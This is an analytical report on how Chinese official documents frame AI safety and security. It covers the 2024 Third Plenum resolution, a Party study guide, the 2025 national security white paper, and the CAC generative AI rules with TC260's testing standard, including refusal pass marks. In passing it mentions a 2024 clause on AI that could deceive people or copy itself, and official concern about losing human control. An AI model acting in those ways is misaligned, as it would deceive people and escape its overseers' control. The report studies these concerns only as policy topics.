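- Article 52 covers social order, including public complaints, organised crime, and the management of neighbourhoods under Party leadership.
- Article 53 deals with neighbouring regions, Chinese interests abroad, and foreign sanctions.

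The official translators chose "safety" for AI, but other English usage varies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used both words in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, its translation of extracts from a Party study guide. The China Media Project, which studies the Party's official language, preferred "safety". *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), by two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses "security" in its English title.

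| Source | English for 人工智能安全监管制度 |
|---|---|
| CPC Central Committee | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| CSIS, heading of the guide's entry | "a regulatory system for AI safety" |
| CSIS, first line of the same entry | "an AI security regulatory system" |
| China Media Project | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| Zhang and Li | "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" |

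The Chinese word is *anquan* in every row. Even within Article 51, the official translators rendered it as "safety" for workplaces, food and AI, as "security" for computer networks, and as both for biology ("biosafety and biosecurity"). The official English shows that the Party was content for foreigners to read the order as being about safety, but not that the drafters had ruled out security.

### How much the placement proves

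The resolution deals with public opinion, technological dependence and public hazards in separate places, and it puts the AI supervision system with the hazards. If the drafters had seen AI oversight mainly as a way to protect the regime, Article 50 or Article 52 would have suited it well, or they could have left everything to Article 40. If they had been thinking of dependence on foreign technology, they could have used Article 14, which orders a system to monitor, warn of and respond to "scientific and technological security risks" and, in the same sentence, calls for China to secure the basic conditions for research by its own means. Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary* reproduces Article 14 in Chinese and English.

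This should not be overstated, because the introduction to chapter XIII tells officials to "fully apply a holistic approach to national security" in everything that follows, and that doctrine puts political security first. The AI order is also in the same sentence as cybersecurity, which in Chinese practice includes some control over what people read and write.

Article 51 may also reuse an old formula. It ends with biology, networks and AI, in that order. The Politburo's November 2021 readout listed them in the same order, but included data security before AI. The repetition could mean that the leadership has consistently seen AI as a hazard, or that the drafters took a familiar list and added a new verb at the end, and both explanations are probably partly true.

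Even taken at face value, the position of the AI sentence in Article 51 is better evidence of the type of harm expected than of its size. A mine explosion or a batch of bad medicine kills people without threatening a whole society. Of the hazards in the article, only the biological risks and the worst disasters approach the scale people usually mean by AI catastrophe. An official could read the article and conclude that AI needs inspections, incident reports and liability rules, as food does.

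Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its senior officials, has objected to that kind of thinking. In a 2025 article on safety limits for AI, he argues that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk and pays too little attention to who creates the danger and to its effects on later generations. He proposes that planners keep an AI "Chernobyl accident" in mind and build in safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. He is criticizing academic work, not the resolution, and he does not speak for the school. But his argument suggests that Chinese experts do not yet take it for granted that AI safety means preventing catastrophe.

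### Xi's explanation

Xi presented the draft on behalf of the Politburo, and Xinhua published his explanation on 21 July 2024. In the Chinese text, he begins with the Party's record, arguing that reform enabled China to catch up with the times "in great strides" and that only further reform will open up the next stage of modernisation. The same argument appears in Xinhua's Japanese version.

In a passage on technology that Bit Wise quotes, Xi tells the plenum that China's capacity for innovation falls short of what high-quality development needs, and that its reliance on key technologies controlled by others "has not been fundamentally changed". Bit Wise went through both documents for passages on technology and took every statement about AI from the resolution and none from Xi. This is only one writer's selection, but it suggests that AI safety was not among the reforms Xi chose to dwell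 on. Readers have to look elsewhere for his personal view of Article 51, which is one reason the study guide attracted so much attention.

### The study guide

The Party publishes explanatory books after a major plenum so that its members can study the decisions. Five books, including the main documents and study guides, came out on 24 July 2024, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024). Three Party and state publishers produced them. Teams at two of these, Study Press and the Party Building Books Publishing House, compiled the *100 Questions*. Study Press belongs to the Party's propaganda department, and the other publisher belongs to its organisation department, which manages officials' careers.

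Two passages on AI from the study guide *100 Questions* became widely known abroad through The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). The magazine reported that the guide said China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and that AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". Both passages do appear in entry 97, which explains why China should set up the AI supervision system, but they are milder in context than in the magazine's version.

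The first passage is 摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长. The word translated as "uninhibited" is *cufang*, which Chinese economists use for crude growth driven by adding inputs rather than by efficiency. CSIS translates the phrase as "extensive growth at the expense of safety". The passage comes from a paragraph on high-quality development that calls AI an important engine of growth. The compilers warn against "development first, governance later", which echoes Chinese criticism of polluting first and cleaning up afterwards, and call instead for "development and governance at the same time". They want officials to look for the weaknesses in each disruptive innovation and deal with them promptly, but they do not suggest halting development.

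The second passage, 人工智能攸关全人类命运, means that AI has a vital bearing on the fate of all humanity, so "determine" is too strong a translation. The sentence continues with the observation that countries generally take AI regulation seriously, and it opens a paragraph on why China should take part in and lead global AI governance. The demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" appears in two other paragraphs, once as a summary of Xi's views. The Economist joined two ideas that are separate in the Chinese text, which made the need for control seem to follow from a threat to humanity.

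The magazine's third point, that regulation should come before trouble, is well supported. Entry 97 twice calls for "forward-looking" prevention. Entry 95, on Article 50, explicitly calls for a shift from passive responses after the event to early warning, though it is about national security risks in general.

Entry 97 has no named author, so it can't draw authority from an official's rank. The Economist repeated a claim that Xi had personally edited the guide, but the credits of the *100 Questions* mention only the publishers' teams. The claim may concern another of the guides, or Xi may have approved the text without being credited, but it isn't enough to treat these sentences as his own. They are better evidence of what the propaganda and organisation departments wanted officials to learn.

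The rest of entry 97 has had less attention abroad but is more informative. It lists changes in employment, damage to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations as risks. It predicts effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance, and refers to "unpredictable" risks from a disruptive technology. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, which seriously weakens it as evidence of concern about catastrophe.

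The guide's entry on AI doesn't mention Party rule either. The text is short, so the omission could be accidental, but the entries on neighbouring articles suggest otherwise. Entry 95 describes national security as a confrontation between systems and an "overall war". Entry 99, on foreign-related security, calls for a crackdown on subversion by hostile forces and "every effort" to protect the Party's leadership and ruling status. The guide clearly uses such language freely, yet its entry on AI discusses jobs and privacy. This contrast is stronger evidence for the public-safety reading of Article 51 than the article's position in the chapter.

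The compilers say little about self-reliance. They oppose a "small yard with high walls" in AI, a reference to the American policy of strictly controlling a narrow set of technologies, and call for countries to share more. They also list foreign examples for China to note, including American standards, European regulation, and Britain's 2023 summit on AI. CSIS calls the summit the "AI Security Summit", but its English name was the AI Safety Summit, and its main subject was the risks of the most advanced models. The compilers used the same words, *rengong zhineng anquan*, for the summit and for the system China was to build, so they at least saw the two as related.

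The guide also shows that official writers can handle the doctrine loosely. Entry 97 calls AI security an important component of the holistic national security concept. But Entry 95 names only sixteen fields of national security, leaving out AI, finance, food and data, although the Party had been using the list of twenty since at least April 2022. The entry's list ends with "and many other fields", so it is not strictly wrong. But if an official guide could repeat an old list through oversight or indifference, the exact position of one clause in a 60-article resolution may also be partly due to chance.

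### How analysts read the order

Soon after the text came out, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote a thread about it that Bit Wise quotes. He called the sentence the "clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership and that the leaders intended to act. A month later, Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, but that the concern remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

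The Economist went further and relied more on the plenum's placement of AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters. It took "AI safety" to mean the technology's potential to endanger humans, and thought new restrictions on research might follow. It also presented the call to monitor AI safety as a first. The order to create a supervision system was new, but the Politburo had already asked for better governance of AI security in 2021. The China Media Project traces the system to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi announced in October 2023.

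The China Media Project and The Economist also disagree about how the two articles fit together. The Economist discusses the safety order on its own, while the China Media Project presents it as a way of carrying out Article 40's instruction on generative AI, which would bring it much closer to the control of online content. The China Media Project then describes the framework that the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024. The risks in that framework range from threats to "ideological security" to AI that competes with humans for control. The resolution's structure supports The Economist's reading, because the two sentences are ten articles apart and use different verbs. The China Media Project may still be right about practice, since the CAC oversees TC260 and also enforces the rules on generative AI content.

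Others doubt that safety was the main point. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an analysis of the association China set up to work with foreign AI safety institutes, found that leaders had signalled concern about safety but that their immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth. Zhang and Li see no tension between safety and growth. They consider the supervision system a necessary answer to AI's risks and also a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new growth. They recommend "responsible" regulation in which the government leads and markets and communities help. Their reading fits the study guide closely, and many officials probably also understood the order to mean that good rules would let the industry expand with fewer accidents and less public resistance.

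The leadership's later statements fill in some of what the resolution left out. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, in what ChinaTalk describes as one of his few direct statements on AI. Article 51 uses much the same vocabulary for epidemics and disasters. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai cautioned that such wording can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The contributor said the speech, two years after the Third Plenum, was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but still saw no clear sign that China's leaders shared the international safety community's worry about AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers.

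## What does the May 2025 white paper say about AI?

*China's National Security in the New Era*, the white paper of May 2025, discusses AI in seven sentences across five of its six chapters. It describes AI as double-edged and its risks as unpredictable, and it promises regulation, research and international cooperation. It does not mention AI escaping human control, or people using it to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also omits AI-generated political propaganda, which the minister of state security later put first on his own list of dangers.

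The official English version of the white paper says China already has an AI supervision system, but the Chinese wording is vaguer. China's legislature does not appear to have passed a general AI law in the eighteen months after publication.

### The document and its readers

The State Council Information Office published the paper on 12 May 2025. It was China's first white paper on national security, as Fan (2025) reported in *China releases first white paper on national security* for the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*. CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* treats the July 2019 defence white paper as the nearest earlier equivalent.

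The white paper has six chapters, divided into 21 sections. Chapter I describes a turbulent world, and chapter II sets out the holistic national security concept. Chapter III reviews what China has done to protect Party rule, the public, the economy, territory and emerging technologies. Chapter IV explains how officials should combine security with development and openness. Chapter V presents the Global Security Initiative, China's proposal for international security, and chapter VI covers reforms to security institutions up to 2035.

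In *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Goto (2025) found that the white paper overlaps widely with earlier official documents and with speeches by Xi and other leaders. This is also true of the AI passages, where the grouping of networks, data and AI goes back to the Politburo's 2021 readout and the supervision system goes back to the Third Plenum.

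The government wrote the white paper for readers at home and abroad. Xinhua's *China releases white paper on national security* (2025) lists improving international understanding of China's security policy as one of the white paper's aims. *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era*, from the Czech think tank European Values Center, interprets the white paper as a response to accusations that China threatens the world.

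Foreign readers at first had only a short English abstract, as Hope (2025) pointed out in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. He suggested that the Party might want foreigners to focus on some parts of the text and not others, but admitted that he was speculating. The full official English version gives this idea a little support, because it omits the Chinese text's statement that others still control some of China's key technologies.

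*New White Paper* (Erickson, 2025) reproduces the white paper's abstract and Xinhua's longer summary. Neither mentions AI. The closest reference is in the summary, to "the safety and reliability of emerging fields".

The white paper is not a national security strategy, and China has never published one. The French analyst Mathieu Duchâtel, cited by Goto, suggests that it might serve as guidance for the five years from 2026. That would help to explain why no successor to the 2021–2025 strategy has appeared. But most of the white paper is a record of past work, and it lists the old strategy as an achievement without announcing a new one. Hope also cautions that white papers may not be authoritative policy documents.

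### Unpredictable risks

The white paper makes its only general statement about what could go wrong with AI in section I.1, at the end of a survey of world trends that also covers geopolitical conflict, trade barriers and "non-traditional" threats such as epidemics. It calls technology double-edged. It says that AI, quantum technology and biotechnology give people new powers to understand and change the world, but also bring "unpredictable risks and challenges" that affect national security and social stability in every country and could even reshape the international security landscape.

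The sentence lists states, social order and the balance between powers as the things at risk, but does not explain how the harm would come about. The word "unpredictable", which the Party's 2024 study guide had also used for AI, could cover a catastrophe, but it could also cover mass unemployment or a rival army with better targeting software. The sentence also covers quantum technology, which nobody expects to escape human control. The passage describes frontier technology in general, so it is weak evidence of any specific fear about AI.

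Section II.5 of the white paper calls for plans for worst-case scenarios and for vigilance against "black swans" (rare shocks that nobody foresees) and "gray rhinos" (large, obvious dangers that people ignore). It gives priority to systemic risks that could delay or derail China's national rejuvenation. A severe AI accident would presumably qualify as such a risk, but the passage does not name any technology.

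Two other mentions of AI add little about danger. Section II.1 only names AI in its list of twenty fields. Section III.3, on self-reliance, names AI and quantum information as areas for forward planning in research, directly after a passage on chips, industrial software and seeds. The implied danger is falling behind. The section then lists recent breakthroughs in quantum computing prototypes, a lunar probe and an ocean drilling ship, but no AI system, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025.

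Later in the same section, the white paper mentions monitoring, early warning and response systems for "technology security risks", better regulation of emerging technologies, and ethical requirements at every stage of research. It does not specify whether these risks are dangers that technology creates or threats to China's access to it.

The white paper addresses its most concrete social harm in section IV.1, which asks officials to manage the relationships between capital and labour and between technology and employment, so that more people share the gains from innovation. The section also states most directly why new technologies should be regulated, which is to balance industrial development and social stability. In Chinese official usage, social stability covers both public order and people's welfare, so job losses from AI could concern officials on either ground.

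Section III.1, on Party rule, does not mention AI, though it would have been the natural place to present AI as a political threat. The section covers ideology, public opinion, a "clean cyberspace" and infiltration by hostile forces. Only ten months earlier, the Third Plenum had put generative AI in a chapter on culture and public opinion.

### AI among the emerging fields

Section III.5 contains the white paper's main passage on AI security. It begins by calling emerging fields a "new frontier for national security" and concedes that technology and its governance are out of balance. The official English version is more explicit than the Chinese, saying that technology has "outpaced" governance. This imbalance raises questions of security, social governance and ethics, which the white paper describes as a long-term challenge for every country.

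The white paper's remedy is a set of administrative methods. It calls for "agile governance" (changing the rules quickly as the technology changes), "tiered and categorized management" (stricter treatment for riskier uses), and prompt responses when something goes wrong. A later paragraph covers networks, data and AI together. Its sentence on AI gives two principles, giving development and security equal weight and combining innovation with law-based governance. The paragraph also refers to a system for supervising and assessing AI safety, and to a protective system covering people, technology, physical things and management. The official English version translates "things" as "infrastructure".

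The white paper adds "assessment" (*pinggu*) to the "supervision" (*jianguan*) that the Third Plenum had ordered. This suggests that somebody will test or review AI systems, but the white paper does not specify who would do this, what they would look for or what a developer would have to do after a bad result.

The neighbouring fields get much more detail:

- For data, the drafters name six mechanisms, including security reviews, export controls and countermeasures against other countries.
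- For biology, they mention emergency plans, research on vaccines and new drugs, and controls along the whole chain of risk.
- For nuclear safety, they list what the state supervises: facilities, materials, activities and radioactive substances.

A comparable list for AI might have included computing centres, large models or certain dangerous capabilities. The white paper probably has no such list because the field is so young. Data security and biosecurity had their own laws by 2021, and nuclear safety had one earlier.

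The white paper also places AI differently from the Third Plenum resolution, which grouped it with disasters, workplace accidents, food and medicines. The white paper covers those topics in section III.2, on the public's sense of security, which does not mention AI. Chapter VI repeats the resolution's four-part division of security work but does not mention AI under any part.

This makes the comparison with food inspection less apt than it was in 2024 and the comparison with pathogens and reactors more apt. Still, computer networks and biology accompany AI in both documents, so little may have changed except that the everyday hazards moved elsewhere. According to the opening lines of section III.5, its fields all depend on new technology, which doesn't indicate how much harm each could do.

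### Has China "established" a supervision system?

The sentence on AI uses the verb *goujian*, "to build or construct". Chinese verbs have no tense, and the sentence has no marker of completion, so translators had to decide whether the building was finished, under way or still to come. The official version differs on this from the English translation labelled "very rough" on Erickson's website.

| Chinese | Official English | Rough translation |
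|---|---|---|
| 构建人工智能安全监管和评估体系 (III.5) | "has established a regulatory and assessment system for AI safety and security" | "build an artificial intelligence security supervision and evaluation system" |
| 出台实施数据安全法 (III.5) | "The Data Security Law has been enacted" | "Issue and implement the Data Security Law" |
| 构建科技安全风险监测预警和应对体系 (III.3) | "has been building its monitoring, early warning, and response systems" | "Build a science and technology security risk monitoring, early warning and response system" |

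The official translators put the sentence in the past tense, and the context supports that choice because Chapter III is mostly a review of past achievements. The rough translation reads like a list of orders, but its "build" is not evidence that the AI system was still to come. It uses the same form for the Data Security Law, which had been in force since 2021.

Their choice of "has established" is harder to defend. Two sections earlier, they translated the same verb, *goujian*, as "has been building" in a similar phrase about technology risks. Section IV.1 of the Chinese text says that China is *promoting the establishment* of a safety supervision system for new technologies and business forms. AI is surely one of those technologies, and the Third Plenum used the same noun phrase (*anquan jianguan zhidu*) for AI. China would hardly have needed to promote the system's establishment if it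 were already complete.

In at least two other places, the official English translation also makes unfinished work sound finished. The Chinese text says that China will "gradually" achieve agile governance, but the translation omits that word. Chapter VI of the Chinese text says that the national system for risk monitoring and early warning has begun to take shape, while the English says that China "has put in place" such a system. The translators may simply prefer confident prose, but their wording makes Chinese security institutions look more complete to foreigners than to Chinese readers.

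"Has been building" fits the evidence best. In May 2025 China had parts of a system, including the 2023 rules for generative AI services and the risk framework that the standards committee TC260 published in 2024, and it is not wrong to call these a system. But the Third Plenum had given officials until 2029 to complete its reforms, and the white paper contains no sign that they had finished this one in ten months.

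The official English translation of *anquan* for AI also changed, from "safety" in 2024 to "safety and security" in section III.5 of the white paper. The English text also uses "safety and security" for nuclear matters, but only "security" for networks and data. The translators evidently thought AI carried risks from both accidents and adversaries.

### The promised legislation

Section IV.1 of the white paper says that China is speeding up legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving. The State Council had announced in 2023 that it would work toward drafting a general AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The white paper's promise is looser, since the Chinese text refers to "related legislative work" in these fields, and amending existing laws would satisfy it.

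In October 2025, after the white paper, the legislature's Standing Committee revised the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, and added an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to build up training data and computing power. It also calls for better ethical norms and stronger risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. A second paragraph encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

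This article gave AI supervision a basis in national law, which it had lacked when the white paper came out. It assigns tasks to the state and puts support for the technology before control of its risks. It places few obligations on companies and sets no test that a developer must pass. It uses the verb "strengthen" for safety supervision, so the legislators assumed that some supervision already existed, but they did not describe it.

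Official media have continued to present cybersecurity law as a means of carrying out AI policy. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) is a translation of an article by Zou Zugeng, a professor, that appeared in the Party's *Guangming Daily* and again in *Qiushi*.

A general AI law still seems some way off. In July 2026, fourteen months after the white paper, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) introduced an interview with two legal scholars by stating that China "intends to accelerate legislation" on AI governance, which is almost the white paper's wording. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported new laws from the Standing Committee's early November meeting on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI. In 2024, a senior legislative official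 reportedly expressed a preference for using existing rules flexibly, and that approach seems to have prevailed so far.

Legislation on autonomous driving has moved faster. In August 2026 the Standing Committee began reviewing changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The draft has a separate chapter on self-driving cars. According to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026), it would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling traffic violations that occur while the self-driving function is on. It would also require accident insurance for every autonomous vehicle, require manufacturers and importers to ensure road safety, cybersecurity and data security, and ban exaggerated advertising. Wu Shuocheng, a car industry analyst, told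 the newspaper that companies might have to continuously prove that their vehicles are safe and monitor them in real time.

Even at its first reading, the draft was much more specific than Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. Cars are easier to write rules for because people agree on what a crash is, the police already investigate crashes, and insurers can price the damage. Legislators writing similar rules for general-purpose AI would first have to decide which harms to cover, and the white paper offers no guidance on that.

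### The Global AI Governance Initiative

AI receives the most space in section V.2, on international cooperation, which contains two of the paper's seven sentences on AI. The white paper calls for openness instead of walls, connection instead of "decoupling" and equality instead of discrimination. It advocates an "open, inclusive, universally beneficial, and nondiscriminatory" environment for AI development. The danger in this passage is that rich countries will keep the technology from others, including China.

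The government cites Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as evidence of its contribution. The white paper repeats three of the initiative's slogans: people-centred governance, AI for good, and benefits for all. The initiative itself also opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it always remains under human control. It urges countries to work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and it objects to using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs.

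Loss of control and malicious use were therefore already part of China's official vocabulary by 2023, at least in diplomacy. The white paper's wording on agile governance, tiered management and rapid response in section III.5 closely follows a sentence in the initiative. The initiative's demand for human control comes in the next sentence, but the white paper does not include it.

The white paper does not mention human control of AI, a subject Beijing had raised in the initiative. This may simply be for lack of space, and endorsing the initiative means endorsing what it says about control. But the white paper is about China's own national security, and it adopts the initiative's administrative methods while leaving out the dangers they were meant to address.

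The white paper also credits China with a non-binding July 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and data to use AI. The official English version says that the Assembly adopted the resolution "unanimously", whereas the Chinese says "by consensus", meaning that no country asked for a vote. The English also reads as if the Assembly founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, whereas the Chinese implies that China did.

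In the passages surrounding its discussion of AI, the white paper rejects the weaponisation of outer space and an arms race there, and says that China has banned the export of civilian drones for military purposes. It makes no comparably firm statement about military AI.

China has since made more progress on building international AI institutions than on passing general AI legislation at home. At the November 2026 session, the Standing Committee also ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. This is consistent with the white paper, whose most developed ideas about AI concern who gets access to the technology and who has a say in its rules.

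### How central is AI to the paper?

Two days after the white paper's release, the consultancy Trivium China sent subscribers a briefing headlined *New white paper makes AI central to natsec* (2025). The text gives this claim some support. AI appears in five of the six chapters. The paper lists frontier technologies in three places, and AI comes first each time. AI also shares a subheading with networks and data, while quantum technology is not named in any subheading.

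The white paper, however, devotes little text to AI. The Chinese term for AI occurs ten times in more than 20,000 characters, and four of those are in the passage on diplomacy. Hope counted over 70 uses of *wen*, the character for stability, and 21 of the word for history. The appendix of important security laws includes none on AI. Goto lists sixteen laws from it, with separate ones for nuclear safety, biosecurity, data and food. Chapter VI, which sets out how security institutions should develop up to 2035, does not mention AI, though one would expect it to if AI had been central to the government's thinking.

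The white paper uses AI as its standard example of new technology, new risks and new legislation, but rarely discusses it further.

Other analysts mostly focused on different subjects. CSIS analysed the paper's maritime strategy. Hope described a bid for global leadership by a Party preoccupied with stability, and did not discuss AI. Goto saw both confidence in China's system and anxiety about outside pressure on Party rule, and mentioned AI only when summarising chapter III and listing the twenty fields.

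The Diplomat's *China's 2025 National Security White Paper* (2025) expected the Party to expand its "absolute" leadership over a wide range of fields. The white paper's sentences on AI do not mention the Party, but under the doctrine AI is a field of security and the Party leads all security work. This gives Party bodies a claim over AI policy, but it does not show what they would do with it.

Beyond the Horizon, a Belgian think tank, found a "securitized governance model" in which China's leadership views nearly every policy area through national security. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat to justify special priority, powers or resources. By that definition, the white paper securitises AI only mildly. It places AI on a new frontier of national security, but the measures it proposes are laws, assessments, ethical norms and industry self-discipline, most of which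 a ministry of industry could have proposed without mentioning security. It does not call for emergency powers over AI companies or a role for the security services.

Goto's explanation of the white paper's emphasis on law may be the most useful for understanding its approach to AI. He says the emphasis is meant to justify enforcement at home and abroad, and to help China take the lead in fields where international rules are still open. He cites Xie Bo, a law professor who argued in 2022 that China should stop legislating in response to events and get ahead of them in areas such as outer space and the deep sea. Xie did not list AI among these areas, but the white paper's call for faster AI legislation suggests that officials had come to see it in a similar way. At home, however, they have so far moved more slowly than Xie's advice would require.

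## How much of China's AI oversight protects Party rule?

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it must show the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) that the chatbot is unlikely to produce subversive content. This duty is the clearest case of AI oversight that protects Party rule, and audits of finished models suggest that companies restrict more political speech than the written rules require. But only three of the 31 risks companies must test for are plainly political, and another four could be. The rest are ordinary, non-catastrophic harms such as discrimination, defamation and leaks of personal data.

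### The 2023 measures

The CAC and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023), and the rules took effect that August. Article 1 lists several purposes: the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations (Digital Policy Alert, *China*, unofficial translation).

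Article 4 sets out the political duties. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", a Party list of twelve virtues including patriotism and honesty. They may not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article does not name the Party, but China's constitution calls Party leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a ban on attacking the system also protects the Party. The ban on harming the nation's image is the loosest, since it could cover a true account of a protest or a famine. Article 4 also covers discrimination, intellectual property and other people's rights.

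Whether a company must go through the release procedure depends on its audience. Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A powerful model is therefore exempt if only its developer's staff can use it, even though a weak chatbot with a mass audience is not. A consumer regulator might also regulate only publicly released services, but it would not normally describe the services it worried about in terms of public opinion and mobilisation.

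Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe "filing" as government approval before release. They cite CAC statistics showing that 238 services completed it in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute. The procedure still leaves room for a large industry.

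### What a company has to test

The measures do not explain how to assess a model. The standards committee TC260 did so in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included a Ministry of Public Security research institute and several companies that have to pass the assessment, among them Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

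Like most Chinese standards, it is formally a recommendation, but it describes an assessment that the regulator will recognise.

Under TC260's 2024 procedure, a company can assess itself or hire an outside firm. The assessor marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. The company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal side all sign the report. A company that falls short on a provision can still submit the report, but it must explain why and how it will comply later. This leaves the regulator a good deal of discretion.

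The testing begins with the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", a term that covers 29 of the 31 listed risks. Staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% of these must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean.

For the model itself, the 2025 standard describes four collections of test material. The company compiles them and keeps them up to date:

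- A keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, which the company updates at least once a week. It needs at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. The other 14 risks need none.
- A bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out prohibited content, with at least 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the others.
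- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The last bank means that a model has to discuss Chinese politics, and do so acceptably. A company cannot satisfy the standard with a chatbot that refuses to respond whenever the subject comes up. A model that meets this requirement is harder to build than a blocklist and probably more useful to the Party. TC260's 2024 text also told providers to check what users type and to steer the model toward "positive" content.

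Users face limits too. In 2024 TC260 wanted providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps this provision but lets each provider set its own threshold, which it must announce.

### Counting the risks

Sorting the 31 risks by what they protect leaves four borderline cases: terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, "false and harmful information", and other content that the law prohibits. Each has an ordinary meaning that most governments would accept but could also cover political dissent.

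| Group in the standard | Risks | Political | Borderline | Ordinary harm | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Specialised services | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 0 |

The three plainly political risks are inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. They make up about a tenth of the list. Including the borderline group raises the share to just under a quarter.

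The last row of risks mentions critical infrastructure and automatic control, but it covers only inaccurate or useless answers. In 2024 TC260 also included a general clause asking providers to be careful with AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on uses in malware and biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no test questions or pass mark, and the 2025 standard omits it. Other Chinese documents, such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, mention catastrophic risks, but the 2025 standard does not require a company filing a chatbot to test for them.

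A simple count of risks understates the weight given to politics. The standard lists the "core values" risks first and requires twice as many keywords for each of them as for each kind of discrimination. It requires none for privacy or defamation. But it also requires as many test questions about age discrimination as about subversion, which the drafters would have had little reason to do if they had cared only about the Party.

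### One model goes through the test

A company that does the minimum would have 2,000 questions in its main bank, including 50 on each of the three political risks, or 150 in all. If testers drew 1,000 questions at random, an average of 75 would be political.

| Test | Questions drawn | Pass mark | Failures allowed | Political questions in an average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all listed risks | 100 | 75 |
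| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 | 36 |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 | Depends on the company's questions |

The pass mark in the first test applies to the whole sample. No risk has its own limit, and every failure counts equally, whether the answer calls for overthrowing the government or contains a slur against somebody's occupation. A model could therefore give prohibited answers to all 75 political questions in a typical sample, fail another 20 on other subjects, and still pass with 90.5%. A model that failed only the political questions would almost always pass, because a random sample would almost never contain more than 100 of the 150 political questions.

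The refusal test is much stricter. If the company wrote only the minimum of 20 questions per risk, 60 of its 500 refusal questions would cover the three political risks, and a draw of 300 would include 36 of them on average. A model that answered all 36 would refuse at most 88% of the questions and fail. To pass, it could answer at most 15 of the 300 questions, political or not.

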